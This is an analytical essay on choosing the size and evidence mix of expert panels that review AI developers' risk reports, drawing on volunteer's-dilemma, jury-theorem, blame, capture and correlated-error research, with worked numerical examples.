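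Goeree and colleagues attribute the general pattern to random variation in people's choices, because even a small chance that each person volunteers against their own interest adds up across a large group. They also found that large groups usually contain some people who always volunteer and others who never do. Guha suggests that those who always volunteer are preparing for the worst case, in which nobody else will act. Estimates of how common they are range from about 5% in a large German sample to about 53% in another experiment. In Guha's example with a cost of 0.1, a fifth of each group volunteers for this reason, so every group of five or more has a volunteer.

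This certainty comes from assuming that a group of five contains exactly one such person. If an organiser drew five experts at random from a population in which one in five always volunteers, there would be a 33% chance of getting none. In Guha's model, if one member in ten always volunteers but the rest expect one in five, the chance that nobody volunteers reaches 40% in a group of six.

Suppose that each member of the panel in the illustration has a one-in-five chance of being a reliable volunteer, someone who reports everything she notices, and that the others know this. On a panel of twelve, the chance of disclosure stays at 83%, because the others speak less often, which exactly offsets the volunteers' contribution. By the time the panel has 28 members, the others have stopped speaking altogether. Each member added after that makes disclosure more likely, and its chance reaches 92% with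 forty members. Reliable volunteers could therefore explain why large experimental groups do well without making a panel of twelve better than a panel of six. If half of the members were reliable volunteers, the two sizes would be about equally good, at 86%.

Fromell, Nosenzo and colleagues (2019), in *Are Victims Truly Worse Off in the Presence of Bystanders?*, found the same contrast between individuals and groups in a different game, in which participants chose whether to give money to a recipient. Participants gave less often when others could give too, but the recipient was still better off with several potential givers. Concerns do not add up the way gifts do, since a second report of the same flaw is worth less than the first. Still, each member's greater reluctance does not show that the panel as a whole discloses less.

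Besides the number of others, people respond to uncertainty and guilt. Guha cites Hillenbrand and Winter's finding that people cooperate more when they are uncertain about the size of their group, if the average size stays the same. In the panel illustration, a member who thinks she may be almost alone has more reason to speak. Patel and Smith found that adding guilt to the game increases volunteering and, over certain ranges of group size, can even make each person volunteer more often as the group grows.

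These experiments probably make large panels look better than they are. In most of them, everyone knew that the group needed a volunteer and that volunteering would work. The doubting member isn't sure the test is flawed, and her colleagues may dismiss the concern if she raises it. She also risks her reputation and future work, while a participant who volunteers in an experiment usually gives up a small sum of money.

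### Concerns that colleagues may share

Research on workplaces is more relevant to the problem of duplicate findings. Hussain, Shu and colleagues (2019) ask in *The voice bystander effect* why managers often do not hear about problems that are common knowledge among their staff. Maryland Smith Research (2019) reports in a summary of their research that employees became less willing to speak up about an issue when several of them knew about it.

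The researchers first surveyed 132 employees of a large electronics company and their managers. They then ran a laboratory experiment with 163 undergraduates and a study in which 440 working adults responded to a written scenario. The effect remained when they controlled for whether people felt safe speaking up and whether they thought it would make a difference. This suggests that reassuring members they can speak freely may not be enough if each believes the others already know. The survey alone can't show causation, but the two experiments make the causal explanation more plausible.

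Hussain and colleagues expected the effect to be strongest when an employee's colleagues generally had good relationships with the manager and so could easily raise the issue themselves. On an AI panel, a tester on her first appointment might assume that a professor who knows the developer's research director will mention the time limit. The studies measured how willing each employee was to speak, but did not establish whether the manager was less likely to hear about the problem at all, which an organiser needs to know when choosing the size of a panel.

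A person's reason for speaking may matter as well. Choo, Grimm and colleagues (2019), in *Whistleblowing and diffusion of responsibility*, ran an experiment in which one participant proposed how to share out a pot of money. Only some of the people receiving offers, the insiders, knew how much was in the pot. If the pot was small, an insider had a financial reason to reveal its size, because the outsiders might think a fair offer was stingy and reject it. If the pot was large, her only reason to reveal its size would be concern for the outsiders.

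An earlier version, *Whistleblowing and Diffusion of Responsibility*, reports that insiders who expected to gain from speaking did not leave it to others, even though they could have gained more by doing so. When their only motive was to help the outsiders, they were much less likely to speak if others could. A panel member usually gains little when a developer reruns a test, and most of the benefit goes to people she will never meet. If the finding carries over to panels, she is more likely to stay silent when other members could speak. An organiser might change this by crediting members by name for the flaws they find, although a member who expects to be wrong may not want her name attached.

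### When silence makes others suspicious

In the panel illustration, everyone decides at the same moment, but in a meeting, members can wait to see what the others do. Guha describes a game by Campos-Mercade in which people choose how early or late to help someone. In larger groups, each person is less likely to help and waits longer, but the chance that someone eventually helps goes up. Waiting may be a problem if the meeting ends in ten minutes, but it isn't if the developer will release the model next month.

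Experts' silence can also be informative. *Sequential aggregation of verifiable information* (Hahn, 2011) models experts who speak in turn and care about their careers. They withhold evidence that contradicts the prevailing view, but if that view is wrong, their silence gradually undermines it, so they withhold the correct arguments only temporarily. As the group grows, the probability of a correct decision approaches 1.

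Suppose, using invented numbers, that an expert finds an argument for a model's safety 60% of the time if the model is safe and 30% of the time if it is not. Experts share these arguments freely but keep any contrary ones to themselves. An expert is therefore silent 40% of the time if the model is safe and 70% of the time if it is not, so each silence multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by 1.75. A panel that begins 90% sure that the model is safe will be only 49% sure after four members in a row stay silent. A fifth member with a contrary argument then no longer has to contradict a confident majority.

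This requires listeners to interpret silence correctly. A chair who mistakes silence for agreement would become more confident that the model is safe with each member who says nothing. It also requires members to have looked for supporting arguments, because a member who has not read the report will also be silent.

The 2011 model is more favourable to large groups than Hahn's 2017 model, in which duplicate findings can make a small panel best. If members have similar training and read the same pages, duplicates are common and the 2017 result seems more relevant. The 2011 result also describes groups as they become very large, so it offers little reassurance about a panel of five. In the working-paper version, Hahn (2010) recommends appointing a devil's advocate as a simple remedy for small groups.

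Members could also talk to one another about who will speak. Diekmann argues that the volunteer's dilemma has a definitive rational solution only if the players can communicate freely. On the five-member panel, the doubting member could privately ask a colleague whether he had noticed the time limit, and they could agree which of them would raise it. If he had not noticed it, she would know not to count on him, but she would already have revealed her doubt to someone whose opinion she cares about.

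## Choosing the number of members: preparation, votes and outside pressure

In the last calculation, each member had a fixed 30% chance of noticing the flaw. In practice, that chance depends on how carefully she reads a report of several hundred pages, and she may read less carefully if she knows that eleven colleagues have it too. The number of members also affects how they vote and how much it would cost a developer to win them over.

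### How carefully members read

When one member spends a weekend reading the annexes, only that member loses the time, but everyone benefits from the better decision. Leaving such work to others is what economists call free-riding.

Koriyama and Szentes (2007), in *A Resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem*, assume that each member either studies the evidence, which takes a fixed amount of effort, or learns nothing. The panel then pools what its members have learned and makes the best decision it can. Each additional member who studies the evidence improves the decision by less than the one before, so there is a largest panel on which everyone is willing to study it. The best panel has either that many members or one more.

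As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a risk report is as likely to be sound as unsound, that wrongly accepting it is as bad as wrongly rejecting it, and that one careful reader judges it correctly 70% of the time. Readers differ in which way they think the evidence points and how strongly. Their readings follow a normal distribution, and they share them with the panel. The panel is then right 81.8% of the time with three careful readings, 85.3% with four and 88.0% with five. If a member thinks careful reading is worth the effort only when it raises the panel's accuracy by at least three percentage points, she will provide the fourth reading, which adds 3.5 points, but not the fifth, which adds 2.7. On a panel of five or more where all members behave alike, each therefore reads carefully only some of the time.

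| Members | Chance that each reads carefully | Careful readings on average | Panel is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 2 | 77.1% |
| 3 | 100% | 3 | 81.8% |
| 4 | 100% | 4 | 85.3% |
| 5 | 90% | 4.5 | 86.6% |
| 12 | 37% | 4.5 | 85.6% |
| Very many | close to 0% | 4.5 | 84.9% |

A panel of five does best. A panel of twelve gets about as many careful readings on average, but the number varies more by chance. The probability that fewer than three members read the report is 11% on a panel of twelve and less than 1% on a panel of five.

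The loss from appointing too many members is small here, and Koriyama and Szentes prove that the same holds more generally. Any panel larger than the best size, however large, does better than one two members smaller than the best size, even after subtracting the effort of all the reading. In the example, a huge panel is right 84.9% of the time and a panel of three 81.8%. Koriyama and Szentes suggest that an organiser who does not know how informative the evidence will be might do best to make the panel as large as possible. The published version, *A resurrection of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Koriyama and Szentes, 2009), keeps the small loss from oversized panels as its main result.

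The proof requires that members want the same decision and pool everything they know. It also requires the value of each extra reading to fall by a smaller proportion each time. Koriyama and Szentes show that this last condition fails when each reading is a yes or a no. Members who worry about their reputations may convey only a yes or a no, so the proof does not cover panels like the doubting member's.

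Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada (2020), in *Appointed Learning for the Common Good*, are more critical of large panels. In their model, each member chooses how accurate to be, and the panel decides by majority vote without discussion. A member's vote changes the result only if the others tie. As the panel grows, a tie becomes less likely, so each member prepares less.

How much this matters depends on how much effort preparation takes. Suppose a correct decision is worth 1 to each member, and being right with probability ½ + x takes effort of either 2x² or 50x⁴, measured in the same units. Under the first formula, 60% accuracy takes 0.02 and 75% takes 0.125. Under the second, 60% takes only 0.005, but 75% takes 0.195. A member prepares until the effort of becoming slightly more accurate would outweigh the benefit, which is the gain in accuracy multiplied by the chance that the other members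 tie. On a panel of three, that chance is 2(¼ − x²).

| Members | Panel is right, cost 2x² | Panel is right, cost 50x⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 67.1% |
| 3 | 67.4% | 69.4% |
| 5 | 66.2% | 71.4% |
| 11 | 65.2% | 75.4% |

Gersbach and colleagues prove the general pattern for costs of the form axᵇ when the whole population shares them equally. If b is above 1 and no more than 2, a single reviewer makes the right decision more often than any larger panel. If b is above 2 and overall preparation costs are high enough, a large enough panel does better than a single reviewer. In a later paper, *Do we need a (large) committee?* (2025), Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada likewise find that a small panel or a single person is often best, but that a large panel may be best if costs are low for the first bit of information but high overall. This could be true of experienced model testers, who might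 recognise a suspicious time limit at a glance but need weeks to rebuild the test.

The two sets of results differ partly because the models treat members who do little work differently. In Koriyama and Szentes's model, a member who has not read the report contributes nothing, and the panel relies on those who have. In the model of Gersbach and colleagues, every member votes, and a barely informed vote counts as much as a careful one. Gersbach and colleagues attribute the difference to their model allowing members to be paid and to prepare to varying degrees. The two models also judge panels differently, since Koriyama and Szentes subtract the effort of reading while Gersbach and colleagues measure how often the panel is right. An organiser who wants a large panel can bring it closer to Koriyama and Szentes's more favourable model by having members explain what they have read and how sure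 they are before anyone votes.

Paying members for preparation also helps, but only if the organiser can verify it, for example by recording hours or requiring written reports. Otherwise, payments can depend only on the votes. Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Tejada (2022), in *Appointed learning for the common good*, still recommend a small panel in that case, but never a single member. In their 2020 version, they base payments on the margin between the two sides and assume that members always vote as their own information suggests. On a real panel, payments based on the margin might give the doubting member another reason to vote with the majority.

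Neither set of models accounts for members' reputations, and concern for their reputation among peers could make members prepare more as the panel grows. Experiments also suggest that group size matters less than the more pessimistic calculations imply. The economists Alan Blinder and John Morgan, in *Leadership in Groups* (2008), had students play central bankers setting interest rates in a simulated economy. Groups did better than individuals, and groups of eight did very slightly better than groups of four. But the students had no long report to read and no career at stake, so the experiment is better evidence about pooling judgements than about preparation or disclosure.

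### Blame and the vote to approve

Even well-prepared members may not vote according to what they have learned. Posicor, a drug for high blood pressure, led to more than 140 deaths after a US advisory panel backed it. According to Midjord and colleagues, newspaper articles, one of which won a Pulitzer Prize, singled out panel members who had voted for the drug. Their model includes a penalty for being blamed and shows how such scrutiny can affect panels of different sizes.

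Each member gets 0 if the panel rejects an innovation. If the panel approves it, she gets W if it is good and loses C if it is bad. She loses a further K, the blame penalty, if it is bad and she voted for it. A member whose reading is favourable votes to approve only if

W × P(pivotal and good) − C × P(pivotal and bad) ≥ K × P(approved and bad),

where P means probability given her reading. The left side is what her vote achieves by changing the decision. The right side is the blame she risks, and she risks it whether or not her vote was needed.

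In a large panel, the left side is close to zero because one vote rarely decides the outcome. If the members' combined evidence always reveals the truth, the right side shrinks at the same rate, because a large panel almost never approves something bad. Members can then keep voting honestly as long as the blame penalty is not too large. But if the combined evidence is sometimes wrong, the panel will sometimes approve something bad however many members it has. The risk of blame stays above a fixed level while each member's influence keeps falling. Midjord and colleagues show that in this case a large enough panel almost always rejects, whatever its members know and however small the penalty.

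The next table gives the largest penalty at which members still vote honestly under majority rule. The calculation assumes that the combined evidence is equally likely to favour approval or rejection, and that each member reads it correctly 70% of the time, gains 1 from a good approval and loses 1 from a bad one.

| Members | Combined evidence always right | Combined evidence wrong 10% of the time |
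|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.01 | 0.54 |
| 11 | 0.91 | 0.31 |
| 21 | 0.86 | 0.12 |
| 41 | 0.82 | 0.02 |

If the combined evidence is wrong 10% of the time and the penalty is 0.2, members of a panel of eleven vote honestly, but on a panel of twenty-one some members with favourable readings vote against approval. Midjord and colleagues give examples in which enlarging the panel at first increases approvals of good innovations, because the additional information outweighs the fear of blame, and only later reduces them.

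A larger panel may spread the blame more thinly, but the result still holds whenever the penalty shrinks more slowly than 1/√n, where n is the number of members. Discussion alone does not solve the problem either, because members who agree that an innovation is good would each still prefer the others to vote for it. In an earlier draft, Midjord and colleagues point out that a member may misreport her reading to persuade the others to approve it while she votes against it to protect herself.

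A unanimity rule removes this temptation, because the panel can approve only if every member accepts the same risk of blame. Midjord and colleagues show that members can then share their information honestly and reach the decision that a single well-informed person would make. Like Coughlan's result for juries, this depends on members speaking openly, and they may not do so if they are worried about their reputations.

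In the running case, every member may rely on the same understated score. A large panel that feared blame might still reject the risk report, but it would have rejected a sound report too, so the developer could not learn anything about the time limit from its vote.

Midjord and colleagues looked for this pattern in 174 meetings of US drug-regulation panels between January 2008 and August 2013. The panels had between 3 and 26 voting members, with an average of 13. On average, 64% of the votes favoured approval. Each additional member was associated with a drop of 1.3 percentage points in the share of votes for approval, or about 30 points between the smallest and largest panels. The panels' votes were advisory, but the regulator followed about 90% of them.

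This only weakly supports the theory. The estimate has a p-value of 0.08, so a relationship at least this strong would appear by chance about 8% of the time if size made no difference. Panel size accounts for only about 2% of the variation in votes. The 21 specialist panels also differ in both size and the products they review, so the estimate may partly reflect differences between products. Comparing meetings of the same panel reduces it to 0.9 points, with a p-value of 0.29.

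The regulator also did not assign panel sizes at random. Absences changed the numbers, and on average about 60% of the voters were temporary members invited by the regulator. If it invited more specialists to consider riskier drugs, larger panels would reject more often even without any fear of blame. Midjord and colleagues found no sign that panels with a higher proportion of invited members voted for approval less often. That makes this explanation less likely but does not rule it out, because the proportion of invited members is only a rough guide to how difficult a drug was to judge.

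The model also assumes that nobody learns whether a rejected innovation was good, so members who vote against it are never blamed for a false alarm. Members of an AI panel might be blamed if the developer postpones the release and a longer test then finds no dangerous abilities. If only members who had wrongly voted to reject were penalised, the same reasoning with the two decisions swapped would make a large enough panel accept almost every risk report. An organiser therefore needs to know which mistake members expect to be penalised for before predicting whether a larger panel will be too cautious or too lenient.

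### Members whom a developer can buy or pressure

Larger panels have a clearer advantage when someone is trying to influence the members. *A Capture Theory of Committees* (Name-Correa and Yildirim, 2016) considers a panel whose members all learn without effort whether a project is good for society. Without outside influence, one member would be enough. But the project's owner can promise each member a reward, such as a payment, a gift or a future job, if the panel approves. Members differ in how much they value the reward relative to the public good. In the best design, approval must be unanimous, so the owner has to win over every member, including the least corruptible.

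Suppose approval is worth 90 to a developer and releasing its model could be worth anything from −10 to 10 to society, with every value equally likely. Each reviewer values a unit of personal reward as much as a unit of public benefit. Promising a lone reviewer 1 unit raises the chance of approval by 5 percentage points, which is worth 4.5 to the developer. The developer pays only if the reviewer approves, which happens about half the time, so the promise costs about 0.5. With nine members, the same promise to each costs about 4.5 in total and still brings in only 4.5, so the developer has no reason to make it.

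If members vary in how corruptible they are, a smaller panel can be enough, because each added member makes it more likely that someone on the panel is hard to corrupt. When corruptibility follows an exponential distribution, three members are enough to deter the developer, compared with nine if all members are equally corruptible at the same average level. If the developer's stake were four times as large, the panel would need six members who vary in this way, or thirty-six who are all alike. The best panel is also larger when projects are less likely to be good for society and when members are easier to corrupt on average.

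This gives a reason to appoint members who add no information. Name-Correa and Yildirim also examine a version in which learning about the project takes effort. Only one member investigates, and the others expect to approve. The organiser still benefits from including them, presumably because the owner cannot tell whose vote it needs to buy. Keeping members' identities secret or requiring them to justify a vote to approve can also deter influence.

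If a developer might threaten panel members, the panel should be larger still or its members better protected. Once the panel approves, the developer has to provide any reward it promised, but it does not have to carry out a threat. For example, a developer might threaten to withdraw access to its models from everyone on a panel that rejects its risk report. If it could do so with almost no loss to itself, adding members may not help much, and the organiser would do better to guarantee their access by contract.

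The voting rule matters as much as the number of members. Name-Correa and Yildirim cite Dal Bó's result that an outsider can control a panel at no cost if votes are public and approval does not need to be unanimous. The outsider promises to compensate any member whose vote for approval turns out to be decisive. Everyone then votes to approve, no single vote is decisive, and the outsider pays nothing. Adding a few members to a panel that decides by majority would not prevent this.

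Akkar (2025), in *Optimally Dictatorial Committees*, reaches a related conclusion about panels that get information from both their own members and a lobbyist who wants approval. Letting the most demanding member decide alone makes the panel more likely to approve good policies and less likely to approve bad ones than any other voting rule. It also reduces the effort each member spends gathering information. A developer that writes the risk report and wants to release the model is in a similar position to the lobbyist. So before adding members, an organiser could consider giving more authority to the member who is hardest to convince.

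Part of the argument from these voting models also applies to disclosure. If a single disclosed concern would make the regulator demand a longer test, each member who notices the time limit has something like a veto, and the developer has to keep all of them quiet. This protection is weaker if members who notice it already rely on one another to speak up.

### Fewer or more members in the running case

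The conditions below pull in different directions, and an organiser can change some of them before settling on a number.

| Condition | Favours | In the running case |
|---|---|---|
| Members vote without discussion, and even a little preparation takes real effort | Fewer members | Someone who has only skimmed the report has a full vote but will probably miss the time limit |
| Members explain what they have read and how sure they are | More members, or at least little harm from too many | One careful reader can point out the time limit, and the others can give her view more weight than their own |
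| Members learn something at a glance, but a full check is expensive | More members | Several experienced testers might each question the time limit, though none would rebuild the test |
| The evidence may mislead everyone, and outsiders blame members who voted to approve | Fewer members, or unanimity after an open discussion | All five may rely on one score, and a larger panel might reject the report without saying what is wrong with it |
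| Outsiders blame members who raised a false alarm | Fewer members | A larger panel might accept the report even though several members doubt the test |
| The developer can reward members, at a cost that rises with each one | More members, with approval requiring all of them | The developer would have to offer future contracts to everyone, including the member who is hardest to win over |
| The developer can threaten everyone at almost no cost | Protection for members before extra members | A contract guarantees the doubting member's access to models whatever she says about the test |

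## Deciding which evidence each member sees

All five panel members have the same risk report, and the test with the short time limit may have misled several of them in the same direction. Condorcet's theorem assumes independent errors, so it doesn't account for this. After setting the panel's size, an organiser can still change how far the members' errors overlap by choosing which documents, data and test results each of them gets.

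### The effective number of independent judgements

Suppose each member estimates how long the AI model can work on a task unaided, and the panel takes the average. Some estimates are too high and others too low, so the errors partly cancel out. Statisticians measure the size of such errors by their variance, which is roughly the average squared error. If the members' errors are unrelated, the average of n estimates has 1/n of the variance of a single estimate. If any two members' errors have a correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, the fraction is (1 + (n − 1)r)/n instead. The panel is then only as accurate as a smaller one with independent errors, and the size of that smaller panel is

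n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

| Members | r = 0.1 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 12 | 5.7 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 8.2 | 3.1 | 2.0 |
| Upper limit | 10 | 3.3 | 2 |

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) shows that if the errors of every pair of members have the same correlation, r, a panel of any size is worth at most 1/r independent judgements. At a correlation of 0.3, expanding a panel from twelve members to forty adds about a third of an independent judgement. Five members whose errors correlate at 0.1 are worth more than forty whose errors correlate at 0.3, so an organiser may gain more from giving members different evidence than from appointing more of them. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, reached a similar conclusion about estimates with correlated errors and called the upper limits "remarkably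 low".

Researchers can measure r fairly easily for language models that grade answers, because they can compare the grades with known correct ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) did this for nine AI judges on about 1,000 items. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. *SynthAVE* (2026) found that 21 AI judges counted as about 2.6. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and at 0.34 between judges from different families, so a judge from a new family added more than another version of one already in use. The 21 together still did better than any one of them.

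Human experts also make related errors, though the correlations will be different. Analysts can measure this by asking experts to estimate quantities whose true values are known and noting who guesses too high and who too low. In one such exercise, the errors of all the experts were positively correlated. An organiser could similarly ask candidates to review old safety tests whose flaws were discovered later.

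Members can make related errors without influencing one another. In *The Value of Independence between Experts*, Wright (2024) distinguishes experts who decide for themselves from experts who bring different skills and knowledge. Wright compares ten identical experts who each decide alone to one person checking the same evidence ten times. For example, five machine-learning researchers working separately could all fail to ask how long a professional would need for the test tasks.

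Unanimity is also less reassuring when advisers' errors are related. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulated panels of advisers who are each right 70% of the time. Fourteen independent advisers would all be wrong about once in twenty million questions. When the scores that determined whether each adviser was right had a correlation of 0.5, all fourteen were wrong about once in 66 questions.

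*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) notes that the formula describes how errors average out, so it is only a rough guide to majority votes. It also does not measure the chance that somebody notices a flaw. A twelfth member who hardly improves the average may be the only one who has run a similar test.

### When the whole panel reads one source

Dietrich and List model a jury that must choose between two answers after seeing the same evidence. The jurors can go wrong because they misread the evidence, or because it would mislead even an ideal reader. Adding jurors makes it more likely that the majority reads the evidence as an ideal reader would, but it doesn't make the evidence less misleading. If an observer knows that a defendant is guilty and sees ten jurors vote to acquit, she should expect the eleventh to acquit too, because the evidence is probably misleading. Under Condorcet's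 assumptions, the first ten votes would not change her prediction of the eleventh.

Suppose a test result points to the right conclusion 90% of the time and each member reads it correctly 80% of the time. A member is right if the result is right and she reads it correctly, or if the result is wrong and she misreads it. The probability that she is right is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%. For a larger panel, the probability that a majority reads the result correctly replaces the 0.8. With five members, that probability is 94%, and the panel is right 85% of the time. The last column below shows what would happen if each member had a separate result of the same quality, with independent errors.

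| Members | Majority right, one shared result | Majority right, separate results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 74% |
| 5 | 85% | 89% |
| 15 | 90% | 98% |
| Very many | 90% | close to 100% |

A panel that shares one result can never be right more than 90% of the time. Separate results raise accuracy by about three percentage points on a panel of five and eight on a panel of fifteen, so a large panel loses more by relying on a single test. Members' errors in this example have a correlation of 0.17, so by the formula for the effective number, even a huge panel is worth only about six independent members. Five independent members would be right 89% of the time and seven 92%, which roughly agrees with the 90% limit.

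Those who receive the panel's advice may also read too much into a lopsided vote. Suppose a regulator thinks a risk report is as likely to be sound as unsound, and all five members then vote that it is sound. If their errors were independent, the regulator could be 99.5% sure. When the members all rely on the same test result, the regulator can be only 89.9% sure, barely more than the 88.8% that a four-to-one vote would justify. Consulting more people about the same test could not raise this to 95%. Dietrich and List make this point about criminal trials, where even a unanimous jury of ten million might not establish guilt beyond reasonable doubt.

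Their model counts everything the jurors learn, including what they tell one another, as part of the common evidence. This suits a courtroom, where jurors may not use anything else. But panel members can have evidence of their own, such as experience testing other AI models.

### Why a small panel can do better

When members have some evidence of their own and also share a source, a small panel can be more accurate than a large one. *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (Kao and Couzin, 2014) shows this in a model of animal groups, such as fish choosing where to feed. Each animal votes according to one of two cues, and the group follows the majority. One cue looks the same to the whole group, so it is either right or wrong for everyone. Each animal samples the other cue separately.

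To apply this to a panel, suppose the developer's test score points to the right conclusion 60% of the time and a member's own checks do so 75% of the time. Each member relies on her own checks with some probability and otherwise follows the score.

| Members | 60% chance of relying on own checks | 80% chance of relying on own checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.0% | 72.0% |
| 3 | 73.4% | 79.7% |
| 7 | 74.9% | 86.4% |
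| 11 | 74.5% | 89.4% |
| 41 | 70.4% | 96.1% |
| Very many | 60.0% | close to 100% |

In the middle column, a panel of seven does best. When the score is misleading, a member votes correctly only if she relies on her own checks and they are right, which happens 60% × 75% = 45% of the time. A very large panel then almost always gets the answer wrong, because the proportion of correct votes is very close to 45%. In a panel of seven the proportion varies more, and a correct majority occurs by chance 39% of the time. A single member is right more often than a panel of seven when the score is misleading, but she makes more mistakes when the score is right.

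In the right-hand column, 60% of members vote correctly even when the score is misleading, so a larger panel is always better. Kao and Couzin show that this requires each member's chance of relying on separate evidence to exceed 1/(2 × the reliability of that evidence), which is two thirds here. An organiser with a panel of forty-one would gain about 26 percentage points of accuracy by raising that chance from 60% to 80%, but only about 4 by cutting the panel to seven. Helping members do their own checks therefore makes more sense than dismissing most of the members.

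Kao and Couzin also consider a single cue that each animal samples separately but whose quality rises and falls for the whole group at once, like a smell in turbulent water. If most animals get the wrong answer in the bad periods, a very large group is right only in the good periods. The best group size is then usually either one or as large as possible. An AI panel could face the same problem if its methods worked well on most models but failed on those that behave differently under testing.

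How often small groups decide better than large ones in the two-cue model depends on how common each combination of reliabilities and voting habits is. If all combinations are equally common, larger groups are always better in only 31% of cases. If animals always use the more reliable cue, the figure is 50%. Nobody knows which combinations are common for expert panels, and the model leaves out discussion, in which a member could explain why the shared cue is misleading. Later work on animal groups suggests that dividing a large group into subgroups can help when cues are shared, because the large group then behaves more like a small one, though it loses some members' information.

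### What members talk about

Members who hold different evidence have to exchange it, which makes their conclusions more alike, but Wright argues that this dependence can be useful. One expert may know a fact that rules out an explanation another was considering, and together they can reach a conclusion neither could have reached alone. Wright also disputes a proof by the philosopher Finnur Dellsén that agreement among more autonomous experts is more reliable. The proof assumes that more and less autonomous experts are equally likely to agree when a hypothesis is true. Assuming instead that they are equally likely to agree when it is false reverses the result. So an organiser should try to prevent members from making the same errors, without trying to keep their conclusions independent.

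Groups are bad at sharing information that only some members have. In 1985, the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked small groups of students to choose between candidates for student president. Some facts about the candidates went to every member of a group, and others to only one. All the facts together favoured one candidate, but the facts each member saw favoured another. Psychologists call this arrangement a *hidden profile*. Most groups chose the wrong candidate, because they mainly discussed what they all already knew.

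Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Suppose each member mentions any fact she knows with probability 0.3. On a panel of five, a fact that everyone knows comes up 83% of the time, and a fact that only one member knows comes up 30% of the time. On a panel of twelve, the shared fact comes up 98.6% of the time, but the unshared one still comes up only 30% of the time. Duplicate findings create the reverse problem, where members stay silent because others could speak. The two cases differ because raising a concern can be risky, whereas mentioning an uncontroversial fact carries no risk. Reassuring facts that everyone knows may therefore crowd out a doubt that only one member has.

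A 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod combined 65 hidden-profile studies. Groups that mentioned more of their members' separate information made better decisions, with a correlation of 0.56. The preference for shared information also seemed stronger in larger groups, as expected from the arithmetic above. But most of the groups had three or four members, and only a few had six or ten, so the meta-analysis is weak evidence about a panel of twelve and almost no evidence about a panel of forty.

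Sharing all the facts may not be enough. Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt gave people partial information about job candidates and then had them read the record of a discussion that included every fact. Most of those whose own information had pointed to the wrong candidate still failed to identify the right one. They judged new facts by whether those facts fitted their existing preference. Related experiments suggested that almost half of all groups would fail for this reason even if they shared all their information and worked together perfectly. A colleague who has already decided from the test score that the model is safe might hear about the time limit and think it unimportant.

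Groups talked less about what every member already knew, and found the right answer more often, when their facts covered every option on the same points. An AI panel could ask for the same details about every test, such as the time limit, the tools and the number of attempts. A member would then see that the autonomy test allowed one hour while other tests allowed ten, even if nobody mentioned it.

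The facts in these experiments were true, easy to understand and safe to mention, so the results may underestimate how often facts go unmentioned on a real panel. But experts who know one another's specialities may be better at asking for those facts.

### Evidence that comes from the developers

On an AI panel, much of the shared evidence comes from the company whose product the panel is judging. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, which discusses a new forty-member UN advisory body. In its preliminary report, the body warns that developers carry out many of the safety assessments of their own systems. Tucker and colleagues argue that the report's claims about what AI can do still rest heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them, such as benchmark scores and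 forecasts based on how fast the length of tasks that AI agents can complete is doubling. They want the panel to explain how it corrects for the source of this evidence, not to discard it.

Their article gives examples but doesn't count how many of the report's claims depend on such sources, so it doesn't establish how serious the problem is. "Developer-adjacent" evidence is also a broad category. An outside organisation that designs and runs its own tasks may need the developer's permission to use a model, but it will not necessarily repeat the developer's mistakes. A panel that ignored developers' evidence would also have little to say about unreleased models.

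The criticism still matters for panel design, because the UN body has forty members, eight times as many as the panel in the running case. If all forty rely on the same few benchmarks, the extra members do little to protect the body against errors in them. The problem would remain even if developers were completely honest, since they could still set a time limit that is too short. A panel can depend less on the developer by using its own evaluations, as METR did when it reviewed Anthropic's research-automation claim.

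### Four remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it might reveal in the running case | What it does not fix | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A source list for each claim | Several reassuring statements trace back to one test score | The panel still has no new evidence | Staff time, and help from the developer in tracing results |
| Assigned sections | Someone studies the annex on the test's set-up | Every section still comes from the developer | Fewer members know about each finding, and problems that span two sections are easier to miss |
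| Raw data for some members | Many of the model's attempts ended only because time ran out | The developer still chose the tasks and settings | Secure access, and many more hours of reading |
| Independent tests | The model's score with more time and better tools | The new testers may make the same mistakes as the developer | Access to the model, skilled engineers and a possible delay to its release |

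A source list is probably the cheapest of these, and it helps the organiser decide where to spend money on the others. It is useful only if it traces each claim back to whoever ran the test and chose the settings. Otherwise, a summary, an annex and a press release that all repeat one score would look like three sources. Tucker and colleagues make a similar recommendation to the UN panel, that it publish the evidence submitted to it and explain how it assesses that evidence.

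Whether to assign sections depends on how much better people read when they have less to read. In the earlier illustration, a panel of six discloses the flaw 85.5% of the time if each member skims the whole report, has a 30% chance of noticing the flaw and faces a penalty of 0.2 for speaking up. Suppose the organiser instead gives each third of the report to two members, who each have a 70% chance of noticing a flaw in their part. Each knows that only one other person could report it, so both have reason to speak, and the chance of disclosure rises to 91%. If careful reading raised the chance of noticing to less than about 62%, the panel would do better with everyone reading everything. Assigning two members to each section also makes it possible for a second member to support a finding when the panel discusses it.

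Who reads each piece of evidence also matters. *The Epistemic Role of Diversity in Juries*, which uses a computer model of jury verdicts, suggests that equal representation can help when subgroups have different information, and that a correct verdict may require the participation of a subgroup with especially strong evidence. For the autonomy test, this would mean giving the annex to someone who has built such tests, even if she is the least famous panel member.

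Some members could examine the raw records of what the model did in each attempt. If they form a view before reading the developer's summary, they are less likely to adopt its interpretation. Other members could read the summary and the literature on similar models, so the whole panel doesn't have to spend weeks on the records. But records from a one-hour test cannot show what the model would have done in ten hours.

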